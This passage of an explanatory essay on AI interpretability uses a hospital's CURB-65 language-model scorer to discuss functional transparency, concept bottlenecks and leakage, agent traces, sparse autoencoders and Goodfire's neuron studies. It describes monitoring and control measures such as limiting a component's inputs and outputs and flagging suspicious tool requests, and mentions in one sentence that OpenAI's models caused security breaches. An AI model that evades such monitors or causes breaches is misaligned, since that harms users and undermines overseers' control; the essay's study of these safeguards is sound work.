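The structure does help people decide where to look for errors. Four of the five items in CURB-65 depend on numbers that staff have already recorded. Suppose the model gets each of those four right 99% of the time but the fifth, confusion, only 80% of the time. All five are then right in 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or again about 77%, of cases. But now confusion is wrong in about 86% of the records that contain an error, so a clinician who checks that one item against the notes will find most of the records with errors. If a model went straight from the notes to "admit" or "send home", the clinician would have no separate items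 to check.

### Drexler's case for opaque parts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a general case for building understandable systems out of opaque parts. He thought it unwise to assume that deep-learning systems would ever become transparent. But he argued that engineers can still learn a good deal about an opaque component because they control what goes into it, what it learns to do and where its output goes. He calls this functional transparency.

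One way to control a component is to limit the information it receives. It cannot use or pass on information it never received, however it represents information internally. If the hospital removes a patient's postcode from the notes, the model cannot read it there. Drexler accepts that inference makes this limit less clear-cut. For example, the model might infer the district from a nurse's mention of a local school. The limit also has to cover training data, which a hospital does not choose when it uses a commercial language model.

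The hospital can also restrict the model's output to five yes-or-no findings. The model can then send only 2⁵ = 32 different messages, which the code turns into six possible totals. The model cannot order a drug or cancel a scan through that channel, whatever happens inside it.

Drexler also suggests giving a system outside tools for parts of its task, so that engineers can see which tools it uses and when. The hospital does something similar when it leaves the addition to ordinary code. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally request services for preparing and delivering food. A request for help making neurotoxins could trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how the system represented its plans.

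Drexler expected components to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks, so that a translation system, for instance, could not steer a vehicle. That assumption fit the specialised networks of 2019, but it doesn't fit the hospital's component, a general-purpose language model that can also write code or draft a contract, so the hospital has to rely on limits it sets itself. Drexler did not claim that any particular set of controls would be enough, and he conceded that some combinations of components could behave unexpectedly.

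### Intellectual debt and failures between parts

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain coined the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer without knowing why it works. Such debt can be worth taking on. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and people took it for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. But people who do not know why an answer works cannot tell whether it will still work when conditions change. A hospital may know that its model reads 95% of findings correctly, but if it does not know which cues the model uses, it cannot predict how well the model will perform after a new records system changes how nurses write.

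*The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models* (Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model passes this debt on to any larger system that contains it. Because the limits of what the model does are unclear, engineers find it hard to trace the source of a fault. This directly challenges Drexler, whose controls work best when a component has a well-defined job. The paper also reviews 24 papers that applied systems engineering to AI. Of these, 21 dealt with making systems reliable and suited to their purpose, but only about a third with interpretability and accountability.

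Debt can also build up between systems, even when every part is simple. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27% a day. Each rule is easy to understand, but explaining the price requires knowing both.

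Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as searching a database, and uses each result to choose the next. Zhu and colleagues accept that existing methods can explain many individual components. They argue that these explanations do not add up to an explanation of the whole, for three reasons:

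- The explanations come in different forms. One method highlights parts of an image and another lists the actions an agent took, and there is no common scale for deciding which part was at fault.
- Errors take time to appear. A misreading at step 1 may limit the options at step 3, affect the choice of tool at step 5 and cause a visible failure only at step 8.
- Busy systems handle many requests at once, so investigators may not be able to tell which request caused a problem.

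Their position paper reports no experiment, and its argument applies much better to some designs than to others. The hospital system runs once, in a fixed order, and an error in a finding can affect only the total. An agent that could reread the notes, order tests and revise its own plan would be much harder to follow. Even then, people may sometimes be able to explain a failure by looking at how the parts interacted, as Eisen did with the fly book when he worked out both pricing rules from the prices alone.

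### Concept bottleneck models

The hospital system has the same shape as a concept bottleneck model, a neural network whose prediction has to pass through a layer of named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as an x-ray. The function g turns it into a value for each concept, such as "bone spurs", and f turns those values into the prediction ŷ. In the hospital system, g is the language model, the concepts are the five findings, and f is the addition.

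Developers need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the correct answer. They can train f on the true concept labels, separately from g. They can train g first and then train f on its outputs. Or they can train both together, by making this sum as small as possible:

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is small, training can distort the concepts to improve the answers.

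Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis. The models used ten concepts to predict severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The typical error was 0.418 for the two better concept models and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so using concepts did not reduce accuracy. Doctors already use these concepts to grade knee x-rays, which makes this a favourable case. In a second test, with 200 species of bird and 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The other two concept models misidentified about 24%.

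The main advantage is that a user can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with the recorded values, which mostly came from a single radiologist, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This was a simulation, so it does not show how well radiologists would choose or make such corrections in practice.

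The same test exposed a badly trained model. When λ was only 0.01, putting in the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse, because what the network had learned under each name no longer matched the concept. In the x-ray models, f was also a small neural network, not a readable formula, so a doctor could change "bone spurs" and see the effect on the grade but could not see how the ten concepts produced it.

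### Information leakage

Concept models often pass on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept instead of a yes or no. These scores can carry information unrelated to the named concept, a problem researchers call leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to classify digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a model using only these concepts should have been right 50% of the time. Their model was right 69% of the time.

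The scores made this leak possible. A handwritten 9 might get 0.10 for "is a 4" because it looks a little like one, while a 6 gets 0.01. Both scores indicate that the digit is not a 4, but the difference between them helps the second part of the model tell the 9 from the 6. The researchers had trained the concept part first, without reference to whether the digits were odd or even, so the leak did not depend on training both parts together.

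A second experiment used three independent yes-or-no facts. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true, but the concept model had named concepts for only two of the facts. Those two settle the answer only when they agree; otherwise the third fact decides it. A model given only the labels for those two facts reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest those labels allow. The concept model reached 0.999 because information about the third fact had passed through the concepts named for the other two.

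*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for this:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H stands for uncertainty, y is the correct answer, c is the set of yes-or-no values, and ĉ is the set of scores before rounding. The formula measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values.

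By this measure, a system that passes on only yes-or-no values has no leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says such models cannot leak by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more information about the data than one might expect.

The hospital would face a related problem if its model marked every frail patient as confused. The confusion item would then measure frailty. Because frail patients are more likely to die, this error might make the total a better predictor of death, and a hospital that tested only its predictions could miss it. To find the error, the hospital would have to compare the confusion findings with expert readings of the notes.

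*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, in which the developer shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the answer, and retrains the model. If the model still predicts well, information is leaking to the answer some other way. In the paper's tests, one existing design leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

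However, low leakage does not prove that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found that one scored almost zero for leakage because it predicted the answer directly from the image. Some developers add such a bypass on purpose, and according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), accuracy can fall substantially without it.

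### Concepts and additive structure in language models

Researchers have built the same kind of bottleneck into language models. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a text classifier that first rates named concepts, then predicts the final label from those ratings. In a restaurant review, for example, it can rate "Food" as positive, negative or unknown.

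Text Bottleneck Models come even closer to the hospital's design, because GPT-4 labels the concepts and a linear formula combines them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this takes several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited the method to 250 samples. Its own models handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts without using GPT-4 for labelling, and they can generate text as well as classify it. But *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that many of these methods have only one concept stage, near the output. Everything before that stage is still an ordinary network, and the concepts can leak as they do in image models.

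CALM, a model for records that come in sections, takes a different approach. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, have a language model read each section separately and give it a score. The model then averages the scores:

z = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_M) / M + b

M is the number of sections, ℓᵢ is the score for section i, b is a constant, and z determines the predicted probability. This is an additive model whose inputs are passages of text instead of numbers. Each score depends only on its own section, so a remark in the social history cannot affect the score for the physical examination.

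Karthikeyan K and colleagues compared CALM with ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same language models on three sets of intensive-care records. They measured performance by AUC-PR, which is high when a model identifies most of the patients who died and raises few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on the first two sets and 0.03 on the third. The scores below are averages over the models tested.

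| Records | Sections | Outcome | Ordinary model | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission notes | 8 | Death in hospital | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| The same notes as questions and answers | 50 | Death in hospital | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Discharge notes | 22 | Death within 30 days of discharge | 0.26 | 0.26 |

CALM performs slightly worse than ordinary models on the first two sets. Part of the gap arises because CALM treats each section separately, and a normal test result may be worrying in combination with the patient's age. Adding terms for pairs of sections narrowed the gap in most of the models tested, as did training CALM to imitate an ordinary model. With one 8-billion-parameter model, imitation raised the score on the admission notes from 0.496 to 0.517, compared with 0.532 for the ordinary version.

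CALM's section scores are faithful explanations because the model calculates its prediction from them. But how the language model scores each section is as opaque as before. It gave different risk scores to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. The additive structure revealed this inconsistency but not its cause. In the admission notes, the two most influential sections were the present illness and, more surprisingly, allergies. Perhaps the allergies section is often blank when a patient is too ill to answer questions, but confirming this would require checking the records.

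The question-and-answer version is also limited because another language model, Gemini, extracted the answers from the notes before CALM received them. Readers cannot tell from CALM's scores whether Gemini misread a note.

### Step-by-step traces of agents

An agent's trace is a log of what happened at each step. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, represent it as a sequence:

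τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

At each step, s is the agent's state, such as its current plan and memory. The action a includes any request to a tool, and o is what comes back.

Suppose the hospital used an agent that looked up blood tests itself, and it reported a urea of 6 when today's result was 9. The trace might show that the agent had requested Tuesday's results. An investigator would then know where the error began and could correct it, but would not know why the model had requested that day's results. A trace may also include the model's written reasoning, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that this can differ from what caused an action, and they recommend checking it against the logged requests and results.

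The study compared traces with feature attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Attribution worked reasonably well on the simple task of deciding whether job advertisements were for IT posts. After small changes to the data, its rankings of the most important words correlated with the original rankings at 0.86 for a simple linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

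The agent experiment used 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. The language model GPT-5 read the trace of each run, without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and looked for six kinds of fault. Losing track of the current state of the task was the fault most closely linked to failure. The published success rates were 73.5% without this fault and 37.5% with it, which correspond to 25 of 34 runs and 6 of 16. These figures are approximate, because they imply 31 successes in total and the paper reports 28 elsewhere.

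To test attribution on the same runs, the researchers trained a small formula to predict success from the six kinds of fault, then applied SHAP, an attribution method, to it. SHAP ranked the faults by importance across all the runs, but could not show where a particular run had gone wrong.

The comparison put SHAP at a disadvantage because it received only six yes-or-no labels per run, with nothing about the order of events, and the researchers never applied it to the agent itself. The experiment shows that traces can help people diagnose failures, but it does not rule out that attribution could be useful at individual steps. It also relied on GPT-5's judgement of what counted as a fault. Some faults predicted failure poorly. For example, runs with incorrect tool use succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 57% for runs without it. In a second set of 33 web tasks, only two runs succeeded,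 which is too few to link particular faults to failure.

Traces are useful only if they are kept, and Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems record their reasoning and intermediate states in detail. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents' failures often cross component boundaries, and lists gaps in audit trails among the problems that prevent investigators from reconstructing what happened.

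### Components rented from a supplier

A hospital that rents its language model through an interface loses some of these options. It can still use methods such as LIME and some versions of SHAP, which need only inputs and outputs. It cannot trace an output back through the network's calculations, look for concepts in its activations or search for circuits, because these methods need access to the model's internals. To build a concept layer or CALM into the model, the hospital would have to retrain it, which normally requires open weights.

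The hospital controls the structure around the model even if someone else owns the weights. It can remove information from the notes, limit the output to five findings, use a public scoring rule and keep a full log.

An outside auditor can also learn a good deal through queries alone. They can compare the model's findings with expert readings of several hundred records, and submit pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's age to see whether age changes the confusion finding. With the hospital's logs, they can recompute every total. Cabrera and colleagues describe a proposal to audit a model's developer, the model itself and each application separately, which would help determine whether the supplier or the hospital was responsible for a failure.

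Queries become less practical when the auditor does not know what to look for. In a note of 500 words, deleting each word in turn takes 500 runs, but deleting every pair takes 124,750. If the interface returns only "yes" or "no", the auditor cannot inspect the underlying scores. If the supplier updates the model, the auditor has to repeat the tests, because the old results come from a model the hospital no longer uses.

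### Questions that stop at the component's edge

For the woman of 78, the available answers depend on how far into the system a question reaches.

| Question | How to answer it | Does it require the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Why is her total 3? | Read the point score | No |
| Would she change risk group without the point for confusion? | Recalculate the total | No |
| Did the daughter's remark affect the finding? | Delete it and run the model again | No |
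| How often does the model misjudge confusion? | Compare its findings with expert readings | No |
| How did the model get from "muddled" to "yes"? | Study the computation inside the model | Yes |
| Will it misread a phrase that nobody has tested? | Tests give an estimate; a reliable account of the mechanism might give a reason | Not for an estimate |

The sceptic's second premise is therefore wrong about many of the questions that matter to a hospital, but it holds for the step from "muddled" to "yes", which decides this patient's risk group. A clinician at the bedside can check that answer by asking the woman what year it is. An auditor who reviews thousands of these decisions a year later has only the notes, the logs and whatever access to the model the supplier allows.

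## How far can a trained language model be reverse-engineered?

Finding out how the hospital's language model gets from "muddled since yesterday" to "confusion: yes" requires reverse-engineering the trained network. Researchers can already do this for parts of some computations. In the best cases, they have identified the intermediate steps, altered one inside the network and changed the answer as they predicted. But the methods give a usable account of only a minority of prompts, most of them far shorter than a page of clinical notes. Researchers also disagree about whether the usual tools analyze the right units.

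### Neurons that respond to several things

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention copies information between words, and then a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP, processes the information at each word separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each word. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats attention as fairly easy to interpret, because it computes a relation between words. The MLP is harder to interpret, because each of its neurons fires for unrelated inputs.

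Some neurons are easy to understand. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-2010s found neurons in older text networks that tracked quotation marks, line length and negation. Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In one image network, a neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a polysemantic neuron fires on the nurse's entry, nobody can tell from its activity which of its meanings applies.

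The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by treating each feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across several neurons. A network can pack in more directions than it has neurons. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if the directions point as far from one another as possible:

- confusion: (1, 0)
- fever: (−0.5, 0.87)
- a recent fall: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding number, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If the notes mention only confusion, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading for confusion is 1, and the readings for fever and a fall are −0.5, which count as zero. If the notes mention both confusion and fever, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for confusion and fever are each 0.5, half their true strength.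 Packing therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. Most topics are absent from most texts, so a network could gain a lot from packing.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. Neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network with two neurons and two features might spread each feature across both neurons, even though it had room to give each feature its own.

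### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them again. The usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes the list of activations *x* at one point in the language model, converts it into a much longer list *h*, and tries to rebuild *x* from *h*:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

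x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The W's and b's are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry in *h* is a candidate feature. Its value shows how strongly the feature is present, and the matching column of W₂ is the feature's direction. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises activity in *h*, so that the autoencoder represents each piece of text with a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it, or have another language model do so. In an early demonstration, Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language.

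They later applied the method to one of the company's commercial models. When they strengthened features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in all its answers, so those features affect what the model writes and are not merely correlated with mentions of the bridge.

The penalty in the formula pushes the autoencoder to use fewer active features, which makes the rebuilt activations less accurate, as Chris Potts of Stanford University points out in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes on a comic song about the field. A more readable autoencoder is therefore a less trustworthy description of the model. The penalty also fails to distinguish between some representations that a reader would find very different. It is the same for one feature with a value of 4 as for two identical features with values of 2, so the autoencoder might represent "confusion"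 once or split it in two. Newer designs use other rules. For example, TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest values in *h*, and JumpReLU autoencoders give every feature its own threshold.

Potts also notes that researchers fix the number of features in advance, while the number of possible concepts may be unlimited. If a hospital searched a dictionary for a feature representing a patient's ethnicity and found none, the language model might still represent it. To look further with this method, the hospital would have to retrain the autoencoder with different settings. Potts estimates that retraining GemmaScope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, would cost more than $200,000 in computing time.

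### Tracing a two-step answer

An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where T(x) is the transcoder's prediction. Researchers can then replace the MLPs with transcoders to get a "replacement model" whose steps are easier to follow.

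Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, all at Anthropic, used such a model to draw attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others. To build one, the researchers:

1. run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, which they then hold fixed;
2. replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add an error term wherever the two disagree, so that the final answer stays exactly the same;
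3. calculate each feature's direct contribution to every later feature, which is its activation times the weight of the connection between them;
4. remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, it adds 1.2 to the "Texas" feature's input. All such contributions add up because the attention patterns are fixed.

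In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have learned a direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" from texts that mention both.

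The graph contained both routes. Features for "Dallas" and "state" activated a group of features for Texas. The word "capital" activated another group, which pushed the model to name a capital city. Together, the two groups activated features that promoted the word "Austin". A weaker connection ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Such a diagram is a hypothesis, because the transcoders might do the task differently from the model. The researchers therefore tested it on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and adding the features that represent California in a similar prompt. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". With features for the state of Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". If the model had relied only on the direct link, swapping the state features would not have changed its answer.

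The hospital could use the same procedure to find problems that accuracy tests would miss. Suppose the graph for "confusion: yes" showed features for old age contributing strongly, and suppressing them changed the answer to "no". CURB-65 already gives a point for age, so the system would in effect be counting age twice.

Interventions can test whether a group of neurons is necessary for a prediction and whether it is sufficient. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) calls a group necessary if removing it substantially changes the prediction. It calls a group sufficient if keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves the prediction largely unchanged. In one case, six neurons and four others that are always active were sufficient. The median KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.053, where 0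 means no difference. In a choice between two words, a drop in the likelier word's probability from 90% to about 78% gives a divergence of about that size.

### How much of the model the methods capture

Attribution graphs always end in the original model's output because the error terms supply whatever the transcoders miss. Nobody can interpret those error terms, so a graph explains a prediction well only if they contribute little. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a replacement for an 18-layer model without error terms, and its most likely next word matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

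Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even for those, they thought they had seen only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to interpret one graph for a prompt only tens of words long. The published examples are mostly successes, so they make the method look better than it would be on an arbitrary sentence in a patient's notes.

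The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information moved from the daughter's remark to the final answer, but not why the model attended to that remark and ignored a later entry that read "alert, chatting to staff". For some records, that difference in attention would fully explain the answer.

Results for autoencoders can look better than they are. Researchers often report "loss recovered", which compares the model's prediction error in three conditions:

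loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose a model's error is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 when the autoencoder's version of a set of activations replaces the originals, and rises to 10 when researchers set those activations to zero. The autoencoder then recovers 95% of the loss, because it avoids 7.6 of the 8 points of error that zeroing adds. But zeroing does so much damage that almost any substitute looks good by comparison.

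Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the damage instead by how much training it would undo. By that measure, inserting a single leading autoencoder usually left a language model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several autoencoders, which could increase the loss further. Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models, largely agreed, but added that accuracy is only one measure of quality and that researchers should also ask how well they can explain when each feature is active. Bushnaq's figures are for 2024 autoencoders, and designs have improved since.

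### Doubts about learned features

An autoencoder might also produce readable features that have little to do with what the language model learned. When researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, the features scored about as well on the usual automated measures of interpretability as those from trained models. One possible reason is that text has a lot of structure of its own, and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that responds to the word "muddled" may exist simply because the word is in the input. Some features from trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a high average score for readability cannot establish that they do.

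Repeated training on the same data also gives different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. About 30% of the features reappeared. A feature that appears in one run but not another may still describe something real, since there can be several good ways to divide up the same activity. But an auditor who reports that a decision "used feature 4,127" would have to explain why another auditor following the same procedure might not find that feature.

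Transcoders have a similar problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. The remaining features represented many interpretable concepts that individual neurons did not, but they varied between training runs and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. But the strongest neuron activations explained most of the MLP's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's features.

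Comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods have produced conflicting results. AxBench, a benchmark that Potts helped to create, tests how well methods can steer a language model towards a chosen concept, and sparse autoencoders did worse on it than simple baselines. A later response to AxBench reported that autoencoders can outperform those baselines, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on how researchers choose and use the features.

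*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested autoencoders on a more practical task: detecting harmful requests, including some written in a style absent from the training examples. The team compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on more relevant conversations closed only about half of the gap.

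The unfamiliar requests mattered most, because supporters had hoped that features that represent real concepts would carry over to new situations better than a probe. The team then reduced its work on autoencoders. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a wider change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by their results on those problems.

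These failures are a bigger problem for listing everything a model represents than for using autoencoders to form hypotheses, because a researcher can test a suspicious feature by intervening on it, however it was found. The experiment with Texas and California would be good evidence even if another transcoder had divided the Texas features differently.

### Goodfire's claim that neurons are already readable

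In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible and that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. He presents this as a working hypothesis. In 2019 he and a colleague had found the circuit that became the standard illustration of superposition.

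His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. The famous neuron for cats and cars has a similar explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now says it responded to a V shape common to both.

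Cammarata's most complete evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If a shortage of space forced unrelated concepts together, as superposition holds, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons. The result is a real problem for superposition as an account of this network, though it doesn't settle what happens in language models.

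Neurons in modern language models usually multiply two signals:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the same input, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because u can be negative, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata judges these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

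He compares these figures with two from 2023. Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. OpenAI, in a project that Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The older studies used different models, tools and criteria, so it is hard to tell how much of the large difference comes from the networks.

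The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An evaluator who looked only at strong activations would count one job, while one who included weak activations might count three. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises treating the percentages as a rough guide. He also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but his percentages are for the 32-billion-parameter model.

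In November, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model with expert sub-networks. The researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts each time the model ran, which raised its prediction error by 2.9%, for example from 2.00 to about 2.06. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which researchers also find easiest to describe. Bushnaq's objection applies here too, since a small rise in error can hide a larger loss of ability.

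They then traced what activates each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped these patterns into "modes". As a control, they used random directions, which are combinations of neurons that training would not be expected to make meaningful. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as one that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

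Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide from the description whether the neuron will fire on a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Switch the neuron off, then restore its strong activations as the description predicts them | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
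| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion words or word fragments of ordinary text |

The first result is the weakest because random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" would separate passages about the *Titanic* from random passages, even though the neuron does not respond to most ships. The second is better evidence because a vague description would predict the wrong strengths and repair less of the damage. The third shows that the descriptions also work on text not used to write them, but all three results concern one neuron at a time.

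Other groups have found support for working with neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that neuron circuits can be as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features, at least for matching verbs to their subjects. They also found groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of questions like the one about Dallas. Another team identified 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition. However, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* left many prompts unexplained. Its method may have missed some groups of neurons, or the model may have spread those computations over too many neurons.

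### Objections to the claim

*Media Monitor* summarises the main objections to Cammarata's essay, all made before the November paper. Potts considered the essay hardly more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of the field.

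Potts is open to the study of neurons. In his notes, he had already suggested that modern MLPs resemble sparse autoencoders because they multiply two signals, which reduces the need to train a separate autoencoder. The November paper addresses part of his complaint about the essay by replacing informal audits with measurements, but it does less to address his point that the hard problems remain.

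Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a clear main job, while Hilton's figure refers to the workings of the whole model. The hospital cannot predict what the model will answer when thousands of neurons are active at once just by knowing that one neuron responds to old age and another to disorientation. Cammarata has conceded that some readers took his claims too far, that the essay is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

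In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) thought it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over to the leading companies' own models. Nobody outside those companies can confirm this, because the models' designs are secret. testingthewaters also noted that one original purpose of reverse-engineering was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. But a neuron's description summarises how it behaved on the texts researchers examined, and the harmful behaviour may appear only on texts unlike those.

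Goodfire benefits if customers believe that people can understand and edit language models. It sells access to its tools and, as the podcast Latent Space reported in early 2026, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying the company in 2026 for several times that valuation. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches that summer. Goodfire's financial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong. Qwen's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the measurements, and the results would be more convincing once someone without a stake in the company had done so.

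### Audits and monitoring

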